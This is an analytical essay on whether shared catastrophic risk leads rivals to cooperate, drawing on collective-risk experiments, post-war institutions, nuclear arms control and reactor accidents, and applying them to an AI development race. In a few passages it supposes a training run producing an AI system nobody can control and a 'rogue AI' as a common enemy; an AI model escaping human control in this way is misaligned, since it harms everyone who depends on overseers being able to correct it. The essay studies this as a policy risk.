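If players know the threshold, uncertainty about the size of the loss needn't weaken their reason to contribute, because the contribution that reaches the threshold prevents the whole loss, whatever its size. A loss that is equally likely to be any amount from €10 to €20 averages €15, so a player who goes by averages has as much reason to contribute as if the loss were certain to be €15.

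Suppose that one of the next 50 large AI training runs will produce a system nobody can control, and that each run is equally likely to do so. A developer that cancels its next run lowers the chance of this by two percentage points, but gives up everything that run would have earned. As in the two-player race, stopping unilaterally is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger enough.

Players might cooperate despite an uncertain threshold if the catastrophe were much worse. The amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss, according to Barrett and Dannenberg's formula. Players who knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 would have had reason to cooperate if each stood to lose €95 instead of €15. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can therefore argue that rivals should hold back no matter how unsure they are about the threshold. But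 this argument works only on rivals who agree that the loss would be that large, and they would still have to trust each other.

Tavoni's players largely kept their pledges. So did Barrett and Dannenberg's when they knew the threshold, but fewer than one in five did when the range of possible thresholds was widest. This is a bad sign for voluntary promises to slow down before AI becomes dangerous, if nobody can say when that is.

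### Warnings during the game

An accident might help by showing rivals roughly where the danger begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested how precise such a warning has to be. At an Australian university, 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six, starting with $40 each. Any group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money.

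Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that stayed uncertain throughout. The vague warning did not improve the odds, which were 38%, while groups that received the precise warning had a 61% chance. The precise warning clearly made people pay more in the second half of the game, but with ten groups of each kind, the improvement in their odds could be due to chance.

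Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 in total that would have made them completely safe. The groups paid about $124 on average, although about $2 more from each player would have been enough.

An AI accident would probably be more like the vague warning. In his forecast after the OpenAI breach, Amodei tried to say where the danger begins, but his rivals had no particular reason to accept it.

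A vague warning may have more effect on people who don't believe in the danger. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. In their own experiment, all the players already knew that a threshold existed. An accident that convinced a sceptical government that there is a threshold could change its behaviour, even if the details remained uncertain.

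Rivals could also agree on a threshold well short of where they think the danger might begin, and punish anyone who crosses it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for climate, with countries using measures such as trade restrictions when fear of a climate catastrophe is not enough. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed for superintelligence would give AI companies a known threshold, but the companies would still need a penalty for crossing it.

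### Whether danger changes social norms

Fear might have a more lasting effect if it changed what people expect of each other. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a 30-day online experiment with 286 people in Spain. On each of 28 days, players joined a new group of six, received 100 points and decided how many to contribute. If a group contributed less than 300 points in total, its members risked losing the rest of their points for that day. The chance of losing them was 90% for half of the experiment and 60% for the other half.

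Groups reached the target 75% of the time at the higher risk and 48% at the lower one. The average contribution barely differed, at 52 points and 48 points. But the fair share was 50, so a few points often determined whether a group succeeded.

Each day the players also guessed what the others would give and what the others thought people ought to give. When the risk was higher, these guesses were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another, which the researchers took as signs of a stronger social norm. Players also chose in advance how much they would give in different kinds of group. On average they chose 49 points if most of the others gave little but believed that everyone should give at least 50, and 44 points if most of the others gave at least 50 but didn't believe that everyone should. Public statements about what everyone ought to do, such as "Pacing the Frontier", may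 therefore have some effect even before anyone acts on them.

When the risk rose halfway through, contributions went up immediately. When the risk fell, contributions stayed about 2.6 points above the level other players had reached at the same risk, then dropped by about a third of a point per day. At that rate, the extra cooperation would last about eight days. Fear left a habit of cooperating, but rivals who wanted to build something permanent on it would have to act before it faded.

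To test whether a real emergency would have a similar effect, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with people from the same population during the first wave of Covid-19 (*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*). Danger within the game had made people cooperate, but the pandemic left contributions and success rates about the same as before and norms only slightly stronger. An unrelated crisis may therefore do little for cooperation on AI, even if it frightens everyone.

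### Shared goals and group loyalty

The players in these games had no reason to dislike each other. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif wanted to know whether a shared problem could unite groups that disliked each other. In 1954 his team took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The team split the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept them apart for about a week. Then the groups competed for prizes, and soon they were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

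Bringing the groups together for meals and films didn't help. So the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a blocked water supply and a truck that seemed to have broken down. The first joint effort didn't end the hostility, but a series of them greatly reduced it. By the end, Eagles made up 36% of the friends that Rattlers named, up from 6%, and Rattlers made up 23% of the friends that Eagles named, up from about 8%.

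Critics object that the staff encouraged the fighting and that the boys didn't know they were in an experiment. The sample was tiny, and the study had no comparison group. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist and writer Gina Perry describes a camp that Sherif ran in New York State the year before Robbers Cave. The boys there made friends before the staff divided them, and they refused to turn on each other when the staff tried to provoke them. Sherif abandoned that study, and at Robbers Cave he kept the groups apart from the start.

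Robbers Cave is therefore weak evidence about how groups normally behave, though it shows that shared problems can sometimes reconcile enemies. Those problems were also unusually well suited to reconciling the groups, because they were urgent, neither group could blame the other for them, and the staff had made sure the boys could solve them by working together. An AI accident might meet none of these conditions.

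At a camp in 1949, Sherif had united rival groups in another way, by having them play against an outside team. He thought a common enemy only moved the hostility elsewhere. Research on war partly supports this worry. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) combined data from 16 studies that compared people who had suffered more wartime violence with people who had suffered less. Those who had suffered more took part in community life more often and were more generous in experimental games. The overall effect was modest, at 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, but showed no sign of fading with time.

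The extra generosity went mainly to people's own side. In experimental games, exposure to war raised generous and cooperative behaviour towards members of the same group by about 0.25 standard deviations. Towards outsiders the increase was 0.04, which is based on only four estimates and too small to distinguish from zero. In Sierra Leone, for example, young street footballers who had seen more violence shared more money with their teammates but not with their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had often fought each other, people who had suffered violence trusted others in their own village less.

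These studies can't prove that violence caused the difference, because attackers may have targeted families that were already active in their communities. They also compare people within a society, so they can't show whether war made the society as a whole more cooperative. Bauer and colleagues warn that closer ties within a group "need not promote broader peace".

After an AI accident, Americans and Chinese might draw together if both saw a rogue AI system as the enemy, but probably not if they blamed each other.

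### From students to governments and companies

Experimenters can change one thing at a time, which historians can't, so the games are good evidence about causes, such as the damage done by not knowing the threshold. They are poor evidence about how often real rivals would succeed, because governments, unlike the students, can negotiate for years, inspect each other and write penalties into a treaty.

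In other ways the games make cooperation too easy. The players believed in the danger because the experimenter had announced it, whereas AI developers and governments disagree about whether the danger from AI is real. The players also lost on similar terms if their group failed, while Tavoni and colleagues point out that real disasters harm some countries more than others. And a player who refused to pay only kept the money they already had. A company that keeps racing while its rivals hold back might come to dominate the industry, so a game that resembled the AI race would need a prize for whoever contributed least.

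Governments also act through people who have to please voters or party leaders. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had groups elect representatives to play the collective-risk game for them. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who consistently paid little. Fairer representatives from other groups then made up nearly all of the shortfall to avoid the loss. If both sides in a race between the United States and China chose selfish representatives, there might be nobody left to make up the shortfall.

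## The world wars, the atomic bomb and the Cuban missile crisis

Governments have faced shared losses far larger than €40 a head. Twice in the twentieth century they fought a world war and then set up an organisation to prevent another. The second war also produced the atomic bomb, and governments' attempts to control it are the closest historical test of the claim that a technology can force rivals to cooperate.

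### Two organisations founded after wars

The members of the League of Nations, founded in 1920, promised to settle their disputes peacefully and to act together against any member that broke the promise. The League had no army, most of its decisions had to be unanimous, and the United States never joined. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League condemned the invasion, and Japan left the League. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the members imposed sanctions but left out oil, partly because Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany.

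The League of Nations failed even though people remembered the First World War vividly. The memory made them reluctant to fight anyone, including an aggressor. They all feared another war, but they couldn't agree on who should bear the burden of preventing it.

The founders of the United Nations gave its Security Council the power to order sanctions and authorise force. They also gave five great powers a veto, to keep them in the organisation. The UN could therefore act against a small country, but not against the countries most able to start another world war. It was able to authorise force to defend South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council. Delegates signed the UN Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test, and very few of them knew the bomb existed.

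### Bohr's argument for openness

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied bomb project. He came to see the weapon as an opportunity because it was such a threat. In the summer of 1944 he explained this in a memorandum to President Roosevelt, which he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

Bohr expected bombs to become easier to make, so the American lead would not last. He warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". Countries could avoid an arms race only if they let each other see their laboratories, factories and military preparations. None would agree to that without a guarantee of its own security. The Allies would need to trust one another far more than countries normally do, but Bohr thought the urgency of the problem would help them build that trust.

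This is an early form of the incentive version, but Bohr did not think the danger would produce cooperation automatically. He wanted the United States to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, which would let each country judge how sincere the others were by what they would give up. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that an offer made too late might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

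J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the bomb, described what happened next in a 1964 talk reproduced in *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023). Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill went badly. Roosevelt was encouraging, but in September 1944 he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched. They seem to have thought Bohr wanted to tell the world about the bomb, when he wanted someone to talk privately to Stalin. In July 1945, after the first test, President Truman casually told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and by Truman's account Stalin wished him luck with it.

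By the time of Bohr's open letter in June 1950, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb and the United States had decided to develop a hydrogen bomb. Bohr now appealed to the public as well as to governments, asking people everywhere to demand an "open world". He had concluded that openness had to come first, because negotiators who didn't trust each other could not agree on controls. The Korean War began just over two weeks later.

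Nobody tried Bohr's plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Oppenheimer said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope", though he still thought the attempt would have done the United States good. Bohr's warning about coercion seems to have held up better, since when the Americans made an offer in 1946, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called it a device for preserving the American monopoly.

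### One world or none

Other scientists were blunter after Hiroshima. Albert Einstein wrote in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945 that atomic energy was a menace, and that this was perhaps for the best, because it might frighten people into bringing order to international affairs. He thought they would not do so otherwise. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and commit all their military power to it. To reduce Soviet distrust, he suggested that the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, write the first draft of the constitution.

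*One World or None*, a bestselling collection of essays by Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and other scientists, argued in March 1946 that there was no real defence against the bomb and that the United States could not keep it secret for long. Both claims held up well. But the title implied that the world would either unite or be destroyed, and so far neither has happened. The great powers kept their sovereignty and their bombs, and each relied on the threat of retaliation to deter the others. A danger can make the existing arrangement intolerable without leading people to adopt the alternative its critics propose.

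The argument also failed to persuade the people whose support mattered most. In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists, who understood the physics of the bomb as well as Einstein did, publicly replied to him that a world government would serve American capitalism.

### The American offer to give up the bomb

Even so, within a few months of Hiroshima the US government was working on plans to give up its atomic weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why such a radical idea got so far. The public and officials had just lived through a terrible war, feared that the next one would destroy whole cities, and felt that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already building new international institutions, and the atomic scientists were famous and well organised. The episode is good evidence that a shock can widen the range of policies governments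 will consider.

Disappointment also built support for international control. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and he came to support international control after finding that it didn't. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to create a UN commission on atomic energy.

In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer produced a plan known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw the work. The consultants thought inspections alone could not stop a country from building bombs in secret. An international Atomic Development Authority would therefore own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the system broke down. Countries could still run nuclear power stations,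 with fuel that the consultants wrongly believed could be made useless for weapons. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process, and the plan set no date for it to stop making more.

The report left out penalties because its drafters didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, as a history by OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, explains. Truman then gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch told the UN commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in a speech that Williams (2005) quotes. He had made several changes:

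- Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
- No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.
- A survey of Soviet resources would come first, before the United States revealed anything comparable.
- Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies. He objected that the plan asked them to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

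Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Soviets wanted disarmament before controls, while the Americans wanted controls first. Under either plan, one side had to take most of the risk at the start and trust the other to follow.

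The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Stalin's files, which show that he and Molotov paid close attention to how their position looked. In October 1946 a Soviet scientist warned that they seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved an amendment calling for international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The files contain no sign that he expected or wanted a deal.

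On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The *New York Herald Tribune*, in an article reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called it "a historic agreement on major principles". But the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and never received it. The talks continued into 1948. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and well over 100 by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

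### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The Americans expected to keep their monopoly for years and thought it gave them diplomatic power. They had also sent most of their soldiers home and were counting on the bomb to protect Europe from the Soviet army. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 and does not seem to have feared either the bomb or an arms race. The two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

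Verification was perhaps the hardest problem. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about this. In 1949 George Eliot, a leading American military analyst, called for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities destroyed. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a lifelong campaigner for peace, wanted the United States to threaten war. People who agree that an arms race will end in disaster may decide to attack their rival before the race starts.

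Historians disagree about why Baruch toughened the plan. Some think he wanted to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated, or simply to make the plan his own, while others think he designed it to be rejected. They also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet atomic spying changed American policy. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto probably mattered less than he thought because, as critics pointed out at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not it had a veto.

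Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the talks, because the two countries' interests were too far apart. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The first claim suggests that Stalin would have raced whatever the Americans did, but the second would also fit an assurance game without trust. Historians can't easily tell which explanation is right, because they have much less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking.

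The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are evidence against the claim that an AI accident would force countries to cooperate, even though the bombings were deliberate. They showed the danger of atomic weapons publicly, and far more clearly than any AI incident so far has shown the danger of AI. Many Americans came to believe that the world needed international control of the bomb, but Stalin decided that it was dangerous to be the country without one and sped up work on his own.

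The bomb should have been easier to control than AI in several ways. Governments owned the technology, whereas private companies build most AI. Nuclear tests are hard to hide. A country also gains little from extra bombs once it can retaliate against any attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which the gains from AI level off. But in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were further apart ideologically than today's great powers are, and only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a fair bargain would have been easier to find between equals. The United States and China are much closer to equal in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons then. We can't tell from one failed negotiation how much any of these differences matters.

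### Thirteen days in October 1962

The arms race that Bohr had feared brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962, when American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and considered an invasion. After 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

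Four well-known agreements followed over the next decade: a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. FOX41 Yakima's *Last nuclear weapons limits expired* credits the crisis with starting this process, because it convinced Kennedy that deterrence without any agreed restraints was too dangerous. The case for the crisis as a cause is strong for the hotline, reasonable for the test ban and weak for the other two.

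During the crisis, it took more than 12 hours to process one of Khrushchev's messages, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). American officials had a working paper on better communications ready by December 1962, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement the following June. Several people had promoted the idea before the crisis, according to *High-Stakes Hotline* (Clavin, 2025). But the crisis exposed a specific fault, slow communication, and the hotline fixed it within a year. Neither side had to give up anything to get the hotline, which helps explain the speed.

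Negotiations for a test ban had begun in 1958. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed banning atmospheric tests without requiring inspections. Khrushchev refused, then refused a similar offer in August 1962. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In December, two months after the crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept some inspections. The two sides then argued for months about the details. In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would settle for a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in 12 days.

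So in 1963 Khrushchev accepted roughly what he had turned down twice before. The crisis is an obvious explanation, but there are others. People in many countries were protesting about radioactive fallout, both sides had just completed large series of tests, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, which gave it more reason to get on with the West. The crisis probably brought forward an agreement that was already close. If so, the five years of apparently fruitless talks were useful, because they had produced a workable text by the time the politics changed. Political scientists call such a moment a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide.

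The test ban kept fallout out of the air but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers went on to carry out more tests underground than they ever had in the atmosphere. As Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963) points out, neither tried to negotiate disarmament after the crisis.

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the countries that had them promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961, before the Cuban missile crisis, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 made it more urgent. Fear of a shared danger played a part, but so did the superpowers' wish to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while keeping their own.

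The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, nearly ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against missiles so that both sides would remain open to retaliation and neither could safely attack first. By then the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in nuclear arms, which probably did more than memories of the crisis to make a deal possible.

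Kennedy may have learned from the Cuban crisis that the arms race had to slow down, but Soviet leaders learned that they were losing it, which may have encouraged them to catch up. Soon after the crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. The launcher freeze didn't prevent this growth, because it let each side put more warheads on each missile.

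The deepest cuts to the US and Soviet nuclear arsenals came as the rivalry was ending. The 1991 START I treaty limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, and The Moscow Times (2026) reports that the two countries' combined arsenals fell by about a third within several years of the treaty taking effect. No scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis came just before the treaty.

### What is left in 2026

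The United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, are without legally binding limits on them for the first time in many decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep respecting the limits informally, but the United States let the treaty lapse without responding.

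The 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit remain in force, and the hotline still works. A 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never taken effect, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

In November 2026 Trump met the Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen, and the three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date. Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

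None of these efforts fully passes all four tests of success:

| | Did the main rivals take part? | Was it binding? | Did it address the danger? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1920 | No, the United States stayed out | Yes | On paper, but members would not enforce it | No |
| United Nations, 1945 | Yes | Yes, subject to the veto | Not when a permanent member was the aggressor | Yes |
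| Baruch Plan talks, 1946 | Yes | No agreement | The plan would have | No |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes, but only to keep a line open | Only war by misunderstanding | Yes |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes, but not France or China | Yes | Fallout, but not arsenals | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes, though France and China waited until 1992 | Yes | The spread of weapons, but not existing arsenals | Yes |
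| SALT agreements, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Launchers and defences, but not warheads | The missile-defence treaty lasted until 2002 |

The agreements that have lasted required the great powers to give up little that they badly wanted. The Baruch Plan, which would have dealt with the whole problem, never got past the Security Council. If AI follows this pattern, a frightening incident might produce a hotline within a year, and perhaps a ban on some practice that the leading developers can do without. A limit on how capable their systems may become would be much closer to the Baruch Plan, and so probably harder to agree on.

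### Luck, and who gets to write the history

The Cuban crisis could easily have ended differently. The historian Michael Dobbs told The Moscow Times (2012) that Kennedy "didn't really know and didn't fully control what was happening on the ground". For example, Kennedy did not know that 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, ready to resist an invasion, or that they had short-range nuclear weapons. On 27 October American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even.

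Anyone who cites the Cuban missile crisis as proof that near misses lead to treaties is relying on a crisis that happened to remain a near miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six worlds each go through one such crisis. Two crises end in a nuclear war that nobody survives, two lead to a useful treaty, and two change little. Historians would exist only in the four surviving worlds, and between them they would find that half of the crises led to a treaty and none to war. They would be right about how often a treaty follows a crisis that people survive, but they would badly underestimate the danger of having one.

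This exaggerates the problem for 1962, because a nuclear war would probably have left some historians alive to write about it. The absence of such a war is therefore some evidence that the risk was below 100%, but one crisis can't show how far below. The bias would be complete for an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, because no one would be left to write about it.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey stayed secret for decades, as the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* notes. So for years the public could believe that Khrushchev had simply backed down, and conclude from the crisis that toughness works.

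Governments have kept some near misses secret. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The public did not hear about the incident until the 1990s, and it led to no treaty. People who study whether near misses prompt reform are likely to start with the well-known Cuban crisis and overlook incidents like Petrov's, which changed very little. A full list would probably make near misses look less effective at prompting reform than the Cuban crisis alone suggests.

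## Reactor accidents, the ozone hole, epidemics and the 2008 financial crisis

An AI accident would probably resemble a reactor meltdown or a bank failure more than the Cuban missile crisis. In meltdowns and bank failures, a complicated system goes wrong, and some of the people harmed had no say in running it. Governments wrote binding rules within months of some such disasters, but after others that were about as bad, they issued only advice that anyone could ignore.

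### Policy windows and focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy. He described three streams that run through government more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. The streams can come together during a policy window, but a persistent advocate, or policy entrepreneur, usually has to join them before the window closes.

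A solution often has to exist before the problem gets attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that policymakers tend to move on to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, and that most opportunities to change policy pass unused.

A window can open gradually, as a statistic such as the crime rate gets worse, or suddenly, through what Kingdon called a focusing event. He used the term loosely, for anything from a disaster to a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, defined it more narrowly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public also learn of it "virtually simultaneously". This last feature resembles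 the common knowledge that rivals need in an assurance game.

Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much they will matter. Many disasters get attention and change nothing. School shootings in the United States dominate the news but seldom lead to new laws, because opposing groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. New laws do not prove that anyone learned anything, since many only give more money to existing programmes.

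Birkland (2019) adds in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but can't create new politics by itself. Advocates of reform have to act quickly, because their opponents only need to stall until the alarm fades and people start asking what the reform will cost.

These theories are easier to apply to the past than to the future. Whether or not a reform follows a disaster, someone can explain the result afterwards by saying that the streams did or didn't meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their meaning. Kingdon's account is most useful for showing what to look for besides the disaster itself, especially what people had already prepared.

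### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The two million people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. About 140,000 people left their homes anyway. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

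After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules on operator training, plant design and emergency planning. Within nine months of the accident, the industry had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The institute inspected plants and compared their performance. Every company had a reason to want the others inspected, because another accident at any plant would have hurt them all.

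Other governments sent observers and asked for reports, but no treaty followed. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, credits the accident with speeding up plans for expert teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review plants. The teams started work in 1982 and went only where a government invited them. *When have warning shots led to international agreements?*, a post in the newsletter The Option Space, argues that there was no treaty because the accident did no harm abroad. It had exposed faults in American rules, which Americans could fix on their own.

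The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and harmed other countries by spreading fallout from Soviet Ukraine as far as Scandinavia. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. A decision by the IAEA's board on 21 May started the drafting of two treaties, and member countries adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to warn others about a nuclear accident, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and provide emergency help. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

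The drafters could work that fast because they could copy from guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that the IAEA had published in 1984. The Soviet Union helped write those guidelines and then did not follow them at Chernobyl. Hans Blix, the agency's head, observed that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". In Kingdon's terms, the solution already existed, and the explosion created the political conditions for adopting it.

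The treaty on warnings requires very little, however. A country has to report an accident only if the radiation is likely to cross a border and matter for safety in another country, and it can insist that other governments keep the details confidential. The treaty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers promised to report serious ones. The Netherlands wanted countries to report smaller accidents too, but the conference put that off. Western European countries estimated their losses, mainly of contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviet Union refused to compensate them.

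Neither treaty governs how countries build or run reactors. A treaty on that subject, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, took effect only in 1996. According to the IAEA (2015), its members must, among other things, report on their own plants every three years for review by other members. The warning treaty has lasted, and OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. After Chernobyl, plant operators also formed a worldwide association modeled on the American institute, so Three Mile Island did contribute to international cooperation, but only after a second accident.

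On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people fled. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl. In September the IAEA's members unanimously endorsed an action plan (IAEA, 2011), but following it was voluntary. Canada told the agency's board that the plan would look like "a timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011). Germany and several other countries were unhappy that it did not require governments to let in outside inspectors.

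Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required plants to have backup systems for containing radiation after an accident. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in February 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear-safety official, called the resistance mainly political and said many countries feared the cost of upgrading old plants, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. The European Union did impose stricter rules on its own member states.

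The Option Space attributes the success after Chernobyl to cross-border harm, a clear cause and an agency, the IAEA, that both sides of the Cold War trusted. Cross-border harm does distinguish Chernobyl from Three Mile Island. The other two factors can't explain why Fukushima turned out differently, because the IAEA still existed in 2011 and everyone knew what had caused the accident. Much of Fukushima's fallout blew out over the Pacific, so less harm to other countries may account for part of the difference.

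But governments were also being asked to give up more. In 1986 they agreed to notify other countries after an accident, while the Swiss proposal might have committed them to rebuilding old reactors. The easier agreement already existed by 2011, so only the more demanding one was left. An AI accident might similarly lead governments to agree fairly quickly on a duty to report incidents, but to argue for much longer over rules about how companies build AI.

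### How much was ready before the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine. They predicted that the chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation, though nobody had yet measured any loss.

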